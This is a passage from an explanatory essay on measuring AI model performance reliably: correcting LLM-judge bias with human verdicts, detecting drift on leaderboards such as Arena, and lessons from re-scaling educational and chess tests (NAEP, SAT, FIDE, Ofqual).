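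Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on four sets of human judgements. They sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. Adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, and they recommend sorting and proportional sampling as the starting point. Grading more answers from the groups where people's verdicts vary most can reduce the error further, but it increases the error if the judge is confident about answers on which people disagree.

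### When the human sample is out of date

Human verdicts are expensive, so evaluators are tempted to measure the judge's errors once and reuse them. Whether that works depends on what has changed. This table continues the example with a human sample taken from the first model:

| What changed since the sample | True score | Judge's report | Old Rogan–Gladen correction | Old PPI correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
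| Nothing | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Model got better, judge's error rates stayed the same | 80% | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Wrong answers got more convincing | 50% | 65% | 58% | 55% |

PPI subtracts the old 10-point bias from every later report. This correction is wrong as soon as the share of right answers changes, because the bias depends on that share. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen, despite its wide margins. Their argument assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model, and the last row shows the result when they differ.

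Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates put the wrong model ahead. On biology questions from a standard test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with the shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that was far from zero. PPI++ with separate human verdicts for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

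Fiedler suggests checking q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, for every model before trusting a correction. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In the biology case it was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, which was a clear warning. But the check requires human verdicts on every model, which takes much of the labeling effort that reusing a correction was meant to save. It can also miss an unreliable correction. On mathematics questions, the two models' values were close enough for chance to explain the difference, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were nearly equal.

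Evaluators therefore need new human verdicts for each new generation of models, preferably on each model's own answers. Human verdicts on a random sample of those answers keep PPI unbiased however much the judge's errors have changed. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves a related result for continuously updated rankings: unless the judge is perfect, evaluators have to keep collecting human verdicts for the inference to stay reliable. They can collect them less often if the judge is better.

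### How many human verdicts a judge can save

The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited AI verdicts and the best weight, each human verdict is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

human verdicts without a judge. In the example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 verdicts do the work of 320.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better than this when verdicts are pass or fail and the sample is random. They also proved that the factor can't exceed 2 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. Suppose the model gets one answer in ten wrong and the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong. If the judge catches every wrong answer, it must also reject an equal number of right ones, so half its rejections are false and the factor is 1.8.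 If it never rejects a right answer, it must miss every wrong one, so it passes everything and its verdicts don't help.

A judge can therefore agree with people on most answers and still barely reduce the number of human verdicts needed. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models judged each other's feedback on 366 faulty school programs. They recognised over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. If a judge with rates of 96% and 25% scored a model that is right 90% of the time, it would agree with people on 89% of answers. Yet combining its verdicts with 100 human ones would give an estimate only about as precise as 107 human verdicts alone.

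In Dorner and colleagues' tests, the factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when strong judges graded a much weaker model. Later results are no more encouraging. In *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), adding an uncorrected small judge's predictions increased the effective size of the human sample by 2% on one task and reduced it by 40% on another.

Small samples bring another cost, because the evaluator has to estimate the judge's weight from the same few verdicts. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when this makes PPI++ worse than human verdicts alone. For normally distributed data with n human verdicts, the correlation has to exceed

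$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

which is 0.24 for 20 verdicts and 0.10 for 100. They also found that using the same verdicts to choose the weight and to calculate the score tends to make the intervals too narrow. Splitting the sample fixes this: the evaluator chooses the weight on one half, calculates the score on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels because the methods it tested became unstable with fewer.

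Dorner and colleagues point out that the factor of 2 doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Evaluators can also get around it by using some human verdicts to improve the judge. In *SAJA*, Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model rate each answer on several qualities and trained a small formula on human labels to turn those ratings into a verdict. On one set of paired answers, this raised the judge's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 78% to 86%. If those figures were plain accuracy in an even contest, the factor would rise from about 1.5 to 2.1. The evaluator would still need separate human verdicts for the correction, since testing a judge on the verdicts it learned from overstates its accuracy.

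### What a correction costs

In the same example, with 10,000 answers per model, suppose a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs 12 minutes per answer, about as long as evaluators took in the Remote Labor Index. A human verdict then costs $20. The judge's 10,000 verdicts cost $200, at 2 cents each.

| Margin wanted | Human verdicts without the judge | Human verdicts with the judge | Cost without | Cost with |
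|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 385 | 245 | $7,700 | $5,100 |
| 3 points | 1,070 | 695 | $21,400 | $14,100 |

Using the AI judge cuts the cost of testing by about a third. An organisation that tests 20 models a year to within 5 points would save $52,000 but still spend about $102,000. These figures assume that one specialist reviews each answer, and adding a second would nearly double the cost.

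Comparing two models is harder than scoring one, because if each score is accurate to 5 points, the difference between them is accurate only to about 7. Giving both models the same tasks reduces this error, since a hard task lowers both scores. Liu and colleagues also found that a method with smaller errors on each score doesn't necessarily pick the best system more often, so an evaluator who mainly wants a ranking should test the method on rankings.

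Reusing a correction across models takes less human grading. In the Singapore study, people graded the feedback from five models in about 200 hours, roughly six and a half minutes per program. A correction fitted to those grades reduced the largest error in any model's score from 17.6 points with a single judge to 1.2 points. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges flagged it reduced that error to 2.8 points. The models all came from one period, though, so the study doesn't show how long such a correction stays accurate.

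### Arena's AutoEval

AutoEval, Arena's July 2026 system for scoring new models, uses as its judge a reward model that scores each answer separately. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two scores into a fractional vote. If A's answer scores 2.0 and B's scores 1.5, A gets 0.62 of a vote and B gets 0.38. AutoEval compares the new model's answers with those that other models gave in recent battles. Arena combines the resulting votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates the models' scores in the usual way. It labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted on the new model.

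Arena tested this fairly, by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring only models released after that. The rank correlation above 0.98 comes from these models, and most of their AutoEval scores fell within the margins of error of their live scores. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their live scores were over 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was over 15 points. A 10-point lead is small, since it means winning only 51.4% of votes. According to Arena, the reward model also predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading chat models used as judges.

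Arena notes that even live votes can't reliably separate models within 5 points of each other. In November the top ten text models were all within 26 points, so many neighbouring models were too close for AutoEval to rank. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models before a full evaluation, a use well suited to its accuracy.

On release day, AutoEval has no human votes on the new model with which to correct its score. Arena has to assume that the reward model errs on the new model's answers much as it did on older ones, an assumption that failed when wrong answers became more convincing. The test supports this assumption for models released up to about three months after the training data ended. Because preferences keep changing, Arena says training has to follow recent shifts in taste as well as the long record of votes.

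In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones, using olympiad-style mathematics problems with known solutions. All nine combinations of judge and training method lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them. These judges picked right answers over wrong ones, so the figures don't carry over directly to predicting taste, but they are a good reason for Arena to repeat its test with every generation of models.

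The correlation of 0.98 shows only that AutoEval predicts votes, and voters can favor the wrong things. Suppose the arena's scores correlated at 0.60 with specialists' grades of the same models. A score that correlates at 0.98 with the arena's could then correlate with the grades at anywhere from 0.43 to 0.75. Even a score that matched the arena's perfectly would correlate with the grades at only 0.60.

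A judge's approval can be a poor guide to whether a result is useful. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), an AI judge rated an AI's sales conversations higher, although the AI performed worse. That study was small and lacked verified sales records for the AI's conversations. For AutoEval, specialists could grade a random sample of a few hundred of the answer pairs it votes on, with time to check the facts. The same correction would then estimate how often specialists prefer the new model's answers, which the votes can't establish.

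## Detecting drift and finding its source

Suppose a model's score falls by 20 points between March and September although its developer hasn't changed it. Users may be sending harder prompts, voters may have changed their minds about what a good answer looks like, the evaluator may have switched to a new AI judge, or the company that hosts the model may be running it differently. The fall would look the same in each case, so to find the cause, an evaluator has to change one of the tasks, voters, judge or models while holding the other three fixed.

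To detect drift and find its source, the evaluator needs to archive each edition's prompts, answers, and verdicts, with their dates and the judge's exact version and instructions. Storing them costs almost nothing, and nobody can recreate a hosted model's answers once its owner has shut it down.

### Changing one thing at a time

A new judge should re-grade stored answers before it grades new ones. The models, tasks and answers are unchanged, so any change in scores beyond the judges' usual randomness comes from the new judge. To check for drift in the tasks, the evaluator runs frozen models on current and old prompts, with one judge grading both. To check for drift in the voters or expert graders, the evaluator gives them a mix of old and new answers, unlabeled. The old sample should leave out questions about current events, since a correct answer from 2024 may be wrong today.

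| Symptom | What the check finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scores jump when a new AI judge takes over | The new judge gives stored answers different verdicts | The judge |
| Frozen models solve fewer of this year's tasks | They do as well as ever on last year's tasks | Harder tasks |
| The gap between two frozen models shrinks in live votes | Current voters also split more evenly on stored pairs of answers | Less careful voters, or a change in taste |
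| One hosted model's score moves and the others' scores don't | Given stored prompts, it now writes better or worse answers by the same judge's verdicts | A change by the model's host |
| One anchor task gets easier for new models | Frozen models without web access still fail it | A leaked answer |
| One anchor task gets harder for every model | Frozen models that used to solve it now fail | A broken tool or a grading fault |

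An evaluator who holds a reference model's score constant has to detect drift by tracking the gaps between several frozen models, because the reference score can't change. For example, if a fifth of voters start to guess at random, a 200-point gap shrinks to about 154.

All four parts of an evaluation change in practice. In March 2026 Arena limited voting on videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Previously, other members of its Discord community could vote too. In October 2025 it removed prompts that only looked like code from its coding category. In August 2026 it began to score two image models on their native endpoints instead of an outside host's. In October 2026 it replaced the simple rules that spotted failed commands in agents' work with an AI judge.

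On the same day, Arena changed how it turns failed commands into a score. The old score measured how many turns an agent took to recover from an error, and the new one measures errors per command. Many models' scores shifted, but the scores alone don't show how much of the shift came from the new judge and how much from the new formula. Running the new judge with the old formula on stored sessions would separate the two effects. Arena promised to publish past scores recalculated with the new method, which will make scores comparable over time but won't separate the effects.

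Hosted models can change too, sometimes without notice, as Chiang and colleagues warned, and this matters even more when the model is the judge. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 a set of prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 98% in March to 2% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then tried numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version called most of those prime as well. GPT-4's usual answer had switched from yes to no, so the drop in accuracy didn't reflect a lost ability. This wasn't a test of AI judges, but they also give yes-or-no verdicts, and a similar switch could turn a high pass rate into a low one even if the answers being judged stayed the same.

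Another model can sometimes serve as a control. When the newer version of GPT-4 scored 49 points below the older one in the early arena, one suspected cause was a change in the users. But GPT-3.5 Turbo went through a similar version change, and its newer version scored 1112, 6 points above the older one. If a change in users had caused GPT-4's drop, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score should probably have fallen too. The control isn't perfect, because a change such as a shift towards harder prompts might affect the two models differently.

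### How many votes a check needs

Small shifts take a lot of votes to detect. Suppose two frozen models have been exactly even, and one of them gains 10 points. Its win rate rises from 50% to 51.4%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.0144^2} \approx 9{,}500$$

decisive votes, meaning votes that aren't ties. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection.

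| Shift in points | New win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |

These figures hold only if the evaluator knows the old win rate exactly. If that rate is also estimated from a sample of votes, detecting a 10-point shift takes about 19,000 votes in each period.

Re-grading stored answers takes far fewer comparisons, because only the verdicts that flip contribute to the error. If one comparison in ten flips between the old judge and the new one, about 3,800 stored comparisons are enough to detect a net shift of 10 points. Some verdicts flip even when the same judge grades the same answers twice, so the evaluator should also rerun the old judge if it's still available. To find out which judge is better, people then need to read only the 380 comparisons on which the old and new judges disagree,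 which would take about 76 hours at 12 minutes each.

A 5% risk of a false alarm is too high for a check that runs every week. An evaluator who tracks 20 pairs of frozen models would get one false alarm a week on average. Factories have long handled this problem by setting control limits, usually three standard errors on either side of the normal value, which a stable process crosses about once in 370 checks. With 1,000 decisive votes a week between two evenly matched models, the standard error is 11 rating points, so the limits are 33 points from the normal value. These limits catch a sudden large fault, but a lasting 10-point shift would go undetected for about a year.

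A running total catches small shifts sooner. Let z be each week's deviation from the normal value in standard errors. The evaluator adds it up as

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

and investigates when C passes 4.8. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, catches falls. Random ups and downs keep pulling the totals back towards zero, while a lasting shift keeps adding to one of them. The false-alarm rate is about the same as with the three-standard-error limits, but the 10-point shift now takes about 12 weeks to detect instead of a year.

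The calculation treats each week's votes as a random draw from the same population. In real arenas, that population shifts with exam seasons and holidays, so it would be safer to set the limits from the week-to-week variation in an earlier period when nothing is known to have changed.

### Anchor tasks that move slowly

Evaluations that use anchor tasks can apply the same idea to each anchor. After linking, each anchor has a residual, which is the difference between its current difficulty, converted to the old scale, and its usual difficulty. A leaked anchor answer can raise every linked score, and if the answer spreads gradually, each edition may look normal on its own.

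Suppose an anchor's residuals over five editions are 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4 logits, each with a standard error of 0.3. None is more than 1.4 standard errors from zero, so testing each edition separately would not detect drift. But the residuals fall by 0.2 per edition, and the standard error of that slope is 0.3/√10, or about 0.095, which puts the slope 2.1 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep less than 4% of the time. With dozens of anchors, a few sound ones will look this bad, so the evaluator should treat the result as a reason to inspect the task, not proof of a leak.

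Anchors also move for reasons nobody finds. Some get a little easier and others a little harder, and a different choice of anchors would have given a slightly different shift. This linking error belongs in the margin of any trend:

$$SE_{\text{trend}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{old}}^2 + SE_{\text{new}}^2 + SE_{\text{link}}^2} \qquad SE_{\text{link}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{L}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the anchors' shifts and L is the number of anchors. Suppose this year's best model scores 30 points more than last year's, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. From these errors alone, the 95% margin on the gain is 14 points. If there were 20 anchors and their shifts had a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, the linking error would be about 16 points and the margin would grow to 33, so the gain could be zero. Running more models or repeating each task more often reduces the chance error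 in the shifts, but not the part caused by real changes in particular tasks.

The testing specialists Mazzeo and von Davier examined this problem in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*. PISA, an international school test, based its reading trend on 28 of the 141 questions from the 2000 test, whereas NAEP, the federal test from the Kentucky comparison, had recently repeated ten of its thirteen blocks of reading questions. They recommended using more anchors and warned that questions about the same passage tend to move together. The same probably applies to programming tasks from one software project. If 40 anchors come from ten projects and the tasks in each project move together completely, the linking error is 22 points instead of 11 (again with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits).

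A trend is considered stable if different sets of anchors, each a fair sample of the subject, give about the same result. An evaluator can test this by splitting the anchors into two balanced halves and linking with each half. If one half shows a gain of 40 points and the other a gain of 5, their average isn't a reliable estimate of the gain.

### The reading scores of 1986

NAEP learned how much a small change can matter when its 1986 reading results came in. Average scores among 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen since 1984 by far more than in any earlier period of the assessment. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that officials didn't believe the drop because 13-year-olds' scores and scores in other subjects looked normal, and test publishers and state officials had seen no similar fall. NAEP held back the results and looked for a cause. Its staff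 even considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, on a day of testing, had upset the pupils.

Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, which left the changes to the test itself. The test kept many of the 1984 questions but put them in different positions and next to different questions. Reading now shared its booklets with subjects such as mathematics and science instead of writing. The blocks lasted a minute or two longer and held more questions. The ink colour and line length changed, and pupils filled in ovals instead of circling their answers. According to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, an expert panel added that the test took place 22 days earlier in the year and asked more background questions.

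Beaton and colleagues couldn't estimate the effect of these changes from the existing data, because the pupils and the test had changed together. So in 1988 NAEP ran a bridge study, which gives the old and new versions of a test to similar groups at the same time. At each age, one random sample of pupils took the 1984 test under the 1984 procedures, and another took the 1986 test under the 1986 procedures. Apart from chance, any difference between the samples' scores had to come from the test.

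The differences ranged from 2 to 8 points on NAEP's scale, or 0.05 to 0.22 standard deviations. The largest, among 17-year-olds, exceeded every change in reading that NAEP reported between 1971 and 1984. Readers who took the 1986 results at face value could have blamed schools for a change caused largely by the booklets and timing.

The study didn't explain everything, though. The difference was only 0.05 standard deviations among 9-year-olds, whose scores had also fallen sharply. In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) still found a slight decline at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and a return to the 1984 level in 1988. Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that they called the results "not fully understood" and that NAEP again left 1986 out of its published trend.

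The 13-year-olds' scores had risen slightly before the correction. If their real reading ability fell a little, the new test must have raised their scores while lowering those of the 17-year-olds. In that case, adding the same number of points to everybody's score to make up for the 17-year-olds' fall would have made the 13-year-olds' results less accurate. The expert panel also noticed that the spread between strong and weak pupils had widened in 1986, which an average doesn't show.

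One panel member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued that the fall was real and suggested that schools' move away from phonics had hurt weaker young readers. The majority replied that changes in teaching don't work that fast. The bridge study mostly supports the majority, as does the recovery by 1988, which would be surprisingly quick if teaching had caused the fall. But the bridge study doesn't rule out a small real decline.

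Zwick and colleagues summed up the lesson as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP now assumes that any change to the test could matter, so it repeats whole blocks of questions unchanged and runs a bridge study when it has to change something. When it updated its long-term assessment in 2003–04, it ran the old and new procedures side by side. The results differed by just a few points (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*), so NAEP could continue the trend instead of spending years trying to explain a break in it.

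Language models don't get tired, and the order of tasks doesn't matter if each one starts a new session. But a new system prompt, a different time limit or another way of marking the final answer can change scores, as the ovals did. *Environment for Embedding*, a chapter on reusing questions from one school test in another, recommends keeping blocks of questions intact and in the same position, in a test of the same length and difficulty, without editing any question. It adds that even these precautions can't guarantee that such effects are avoided.

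### Checking a scale after many years

Small errors can pass every yearly check and still add up, so exam organisations sometimes directly compare editions from many years apart. For the SAT, the US college entrance exam, Jinghua Liu, Edward Curley and Albert Low gave a 1994 test and a 2001 test again in 2005. They linked the two directly and compared the result with the scores from the usual chain of links. The verbal scale had drifted upwards and the mathematics scale downwards. A check on the combined score would have missed much of this, because the two errors partly cancel. An earlier study of the years from 1963 to 1973, when average SAT scores fell, found that the scale had become slightly more lenient, so the real fall was a little larger than the published one.

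Chess players from the 1970s can't be retested at the strength they had then, but records of their games can be analyzed. In 2011, Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used such records to test whether ratings had inflated. They had a strong chess program evaluate the moves available in each position, then measured how often players chose the best move and how serious their mistakes were. They left out the opening moves, which players often memorize. If ratings had inflated, players rated 2600 in the 2000s would have made worse moves than players rated 2600 decades earlier. Regan and Haworth found that the quality of play at a given rating had stayed about the same, so there had been little or no inflation.

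This check works because the quality of a move doesn't depend on who else is in the rating pool. An arena could run a similar check using requests with checkable answers. It could take the models that scored about 1400 in 2024 and those that score about 1400 now, give both groups the same new programming and arithmetic requests, and count the mistakes. If the current models make fewer, a score of 1400 now represents better work than it did in 2024. This check requires no votes, but it doesn't measure tone or taste, and the older models must still be available to run.

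### Arena's change of May 2026

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. From 12 May it counted votes from these battles on its leaderboards, and it planned to add the votes from March to May over the following month. It warned that scores might shift slightly.

For text, images, search and documents, Arena corrected the Bradley–Terry fit for the new votes' two biases, towards the answer on the left and towards the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In outline, for a converted chat,

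$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \beta_1 + \beta_2 s$$

where A is the model on the left, and s is 1 if only A comes from the earlier model's company, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates both β's from the votes, so the models' strengths θ shouldn't absorb the two biases. The announcement doesn't give the size of either one.

The position term seems clearly right, since an answer isn't better for being on the left. The company term is harder to judge, because a user halfway through a long chat may have good reason to prefer an answer that continues in the same manner, and the correction treats that preference as an error.

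Neither term accounts for the harder requests and extra coding in the converted chats. A change in mix like this can alter a trend even if nothing else changes. *Environment for Embedding* reports that Iowa eighth-graders' total mathematics scores looked stable after the early 1990s if computation was excluded, but declined steadily if it was included.

Arena also drops converted battles that the user skips, so every vote it counts from them picks a winner. That alone can widen the gaps between models, even if users' preferences stay the same. Suppose users prefer A in 40% of ordinary battles and B in 30%, and call the rest ties. If a tie counts as half a win, A scores 55% and leads by 35 rating points. If the users who see no difference skip instead, A wins 40 of every 70 votes and leads by 50 points.

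A bridge study would have measured the combined effect. Arena had most of what it needed for one, because both kinds of battle ran side by side for about two months before the change. It could have scored the same models separately on each kind of battle and published the differences. If the differences were all close to zero, readers could safely compare scores from April and June. If reasoning models, say, scored 20 points higher in the converted chats, readers would know not to mistake that gain for progress.

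Estimates for individual models would have been imprecise. Even against equally good opponents, it would take about 9,300 decisive votes of each kind to get a margin of error of 10 points on the difference. With 1,000 of each, the margin is 30 points. Arena could have pooled models by company or type to get useful figures sooner.

Comparing the two kinds of battle also mixes the effect of the voting buttons with differences between users, since people who choose a one-model chat may differ from people who come to vote. Arena could randomly give some of the converted chats the ordinary voting buttons, including the one for a tie. The users in both groups of converted chats would be alike, so a difference between the groups would have to come from the buttons.

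Arena may still have been right to count the new votes. They narrow the margins of error, and requests from the middle of real conversations may test a model better than a stranger's first question. Arena still runs ordinary battles, so it could publish the comparison.

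## Resetting the scale and publishing the change

An evaluator can have good reason to reset a scale that hasn't drifted. The scores may be bunched at one end, with every leading model getting 97 or 98 out of 100. The reference group may be obsolete, or the evaluator may want the score to measure something else.

A reset hides a real trend if readers can no longer compare scores from before and after it, as when a leaderboard sets the average of its current models back to 1000 every January.

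Resetting the scale also doesn't fix every kind of crowding. Arena's top text models score close together partly because many voters can't tell strong answers apart. If Arena doubled every gap, a 24-point lead with a margin of error of 10 would become a 48-point lead with a margin of error of 20, which is no more informative. Harder prompts or more careful voters might help.

### The SAT in 1995

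The average of 500 on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, originally came from about 10,000 people who took the test in 1941. By 1990 about a million school leavers a year were taking it, and they averaged 424 on the verbal half and 476 on mathematics. A pupil who scored 450 on both halves looked equally good at both, but was above average on the verbal half and below average in mathematics.

In April 1995 the College Board, which owns the test, reset both halves so that the school leavers of 1990 would average 500, with a standard deviation of 110. It called this recentring and published a table for converting old scores. Here are some of the entries:

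| Old score | New verbal score | New mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | 500 | 460 |
| 500 | 580 | 520 |
| 600 | 670 | 600 |
| 700 | 760 | 690 |
| 730 | 800 | 730 |

Every old verbal score from 730 to 800 became 800. A college that received a new 800 couldn't tell which of the eight old scores it stood for, so the reset worsened crowding at the top.

The College Board recalculated the national averages back to 1972 on the new scale, so the long decline in scores remained as visible as before. The verbal average fell from 453 in 1972 to 428 in 1995 on the old scale, and from 530 to 504 on the new one. Critics accused the College Board of covering up the decline, which would have been fair if it had published only new scores from 1995 onwards.

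For 1987 to 1995, the College Board converted each pupil's score to the new scale and then took the average. For earlier years, it applied a formula to the old average and spread. The first method is better because the conversion isn't linear. For example, two pupils with old verbal scores of 600 and 800 average 700, which converts to 760, but their individual scores convert to 670 and 800, which average 735.

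### Old norms and above-average states

An IQ score compares a person with a norm group, a sample of people who took the test when its publisher set the scale:

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{norm group's average}}{\text{norm group's standard deviation}}$$

In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn collected studies in which the same people had taken two IQ tests with norms from different years. People usually scored higher on the test with the older norms. He estimated that white Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year. At that rate, a person scores 6 points too high on a test with norms that are 20 years old.

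Publishers therefore re-norm their tests every decade or two. This matters most near a cutoff, such as the score of about 70 used in diagnosing intellectual disability. Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci (2003) found that American schoolchildren near the cutoff scored an average of 5.6 points lower when they took a newly normed test. Some became eligible for support because the publisher had updated its norms.

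Re-norming keeps IQ scores useful for comparing people of the same generation but hides gains between generations, because the average of each new norm group is set to 100. Flynn could detect the gains only because some people had taken both the old and new tests. He doubted that people had become that much more intelligent, and linking the old and new scales doesn't show whether they had.

School tests had a similar problem in the 1980s. John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, surveyed all 50 states and reported in 1987 that no state's average elementary score was below the national average. This was possible because the "national average" came from a norm group tested some years earlier. If pupils have gained 0.3 standard deviations since the norm year, 62% of them will be above the old average.

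Robert Linn, Elizabeth Graue and Nancy Sanders checked Cannell's claim with their own data, published in 1990, and confirmed that nearly all states reported above-average results for elementary schools. Old norms partly explained this. Another likely reason was that many districts reused the same test form year after year, so teachers got to know the questions.

If pupils have really improved, new norms correct the comparison, and the publisher should report the gain. If they have only become familiar with the test, new norms would build a false gain into the average, and the schools need a new test. Koretz, who made the Kentucky comparison, and his colleagues described the effect of familiarity in a large district that switched tests. Third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year, then returned to their old level within four years.

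An AI evaluator who finds that every model scores above an old baseline has to make the same distinction. Testing the models on new tasks of the same kind, as in the Kentucky audit, would show how much of the gain is real.

### FIDE's adjustment in 2024

The international chess federation, FIDE, had a problem at the lower end of its scale. Many young players had entered with low ratings and improved faster than their ratings rose, taking points from established players along the way. On 1 March 2024 FIDE raised every standard rating below 2000 with one formula:

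$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + 0.4 \times (2000 - R_{\text{old}})$$

A player rated 1000 moved to 1400, one rated 1500 to 1700, and one rated 1900 to 1940. Players kept their order, and ratings of 2000 or more did not change.

FIDE's reset changed the predicted results of games, which adding the same constant to everyone's rating would not have done. Before the reset, a player rated 1800 was 400 points ahead of one rated 1400, and the formula predicted that the stronger player would score 91%. Afterwards they were at 1880 and 1640, and the formula predicted 80%. Anyone could check the new predictions against game results. Jeff Sonas, the statistician whose analysis FIDE used, had found that the favourites in such games were scoring less than their ratings predicted.

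FIDE also raised the lowest possible rating from 1000 to 1400 and changed how it calculates a newcomer's first rating. Without a change like this, new players would have kept entering with ratings that were too low, and FIDE would soon have had to reset the scale again.

A leaderboard could apply the same test. If models win 80% of their battles against opponents rated 400 points lower, rather than the predicted 91%, shrinking the gaps is justified. If the predictions are right, a reset that changes the gaps needs another justification.

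### England's separate check on standards

Between 1963 and 1987, exam boards in England gave an A to roughly the top 10% of entrants in each A-level subject, so the share of As couldn't show whether pupils were improving.

England now uses a more flexible arrangement for GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The boards predict each year's grades from how well the same pupils did in tests at age 11, then set the grade boundaries so that the results are close to the predictions. A stronger group can get more high grades, but if the pupils did about as well on the earlier tests as previous years' pupils, the grade shares hardly change. This protects pupils when a paper is unusually hard, or when teachers are still learning a new syllabus. It would also hide a real improvement in secondary schools, since tests taken at 11 wouldn't reflect it.

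Ofqual, the exam regulator, therefore has a separate National Reference Test. Since 2017, several thousand pupils in about 300 schools have taken a test in English or mathematics each year, shortly before their GCSEs. Most of the questions stay the same and remain secret. Pupils and schools don't get individual results, so they have nothing to gain by preparing. If performance clearly changes, Ofqual can tell the boards to award more or fewer high grades.

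The pandemic showed why a separate check is useful. Teachers set the grades in 2020 and 2021, and the share of UK entries at grade 7 or above rose from 20.8% in 2019 to 28.9% in 2021. The reference test results did not support an improvement that large, and in 2022 its mathematics results were somewhat lower than in early 2020. Ofqual had already announced that it would bring grades back down in two steps, in 2022 and 2023, so schools and universities knew about the reset in advance.

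AI leaderboards have no such check. An equivalent would need a fixed set of tasks that experts or programs can grade, kept as secret as anchor tasks. It would also need an operator who doesn't run the leaderboard. The operator should publish results only for groups of models, since publishing a score for each model would give developers a reason to train for the test.

Once a year, for example, the operator could give 200 tasks to ten models that score about 1500 and compare their pass rate with that of the ten models that scored about 1500 the year before. If models with the same score usually differ by about 5 percentage points on these tasks, the 95% margin on the change is also about 5 points. At $20 per answer, as in the earlier example, specialists would cost $40,000 a year. This check would show whether a score of 1500 still represents roughly the same performance, but it would miss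 small changes.

### Eight versions of one index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis released eight versions of it between June and November 2026, from 4.1 to 5.0.1. The top score was 73 on version 3, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and 50 on version 4.0 in January. It was 63 in August, 53 in September and 58 in October. Because the index changed between versions, plotting these scores as one line would be misleading.

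Artificial Analysis had mostly good reasons for the changes. It dropped IFBench in June because the benchmark no longer separated the best models. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond for the same reason and doubled the weight of private tests to 40% to make the index harder to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It had held back updates to keep the index stable through several big model launches, then brought some forward because models were improving so quickly.

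But the changes made a better model look worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 in July and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at 53 in September. On the September version, however, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47, so GPT-6 Astra had improved by 6 points.

The company's announcements include scores for at least five models on both the summer and September versions:

| Model | Summer (4.1 or 4.1.1) | September (4.3) | Change |
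|---|---|---|---|
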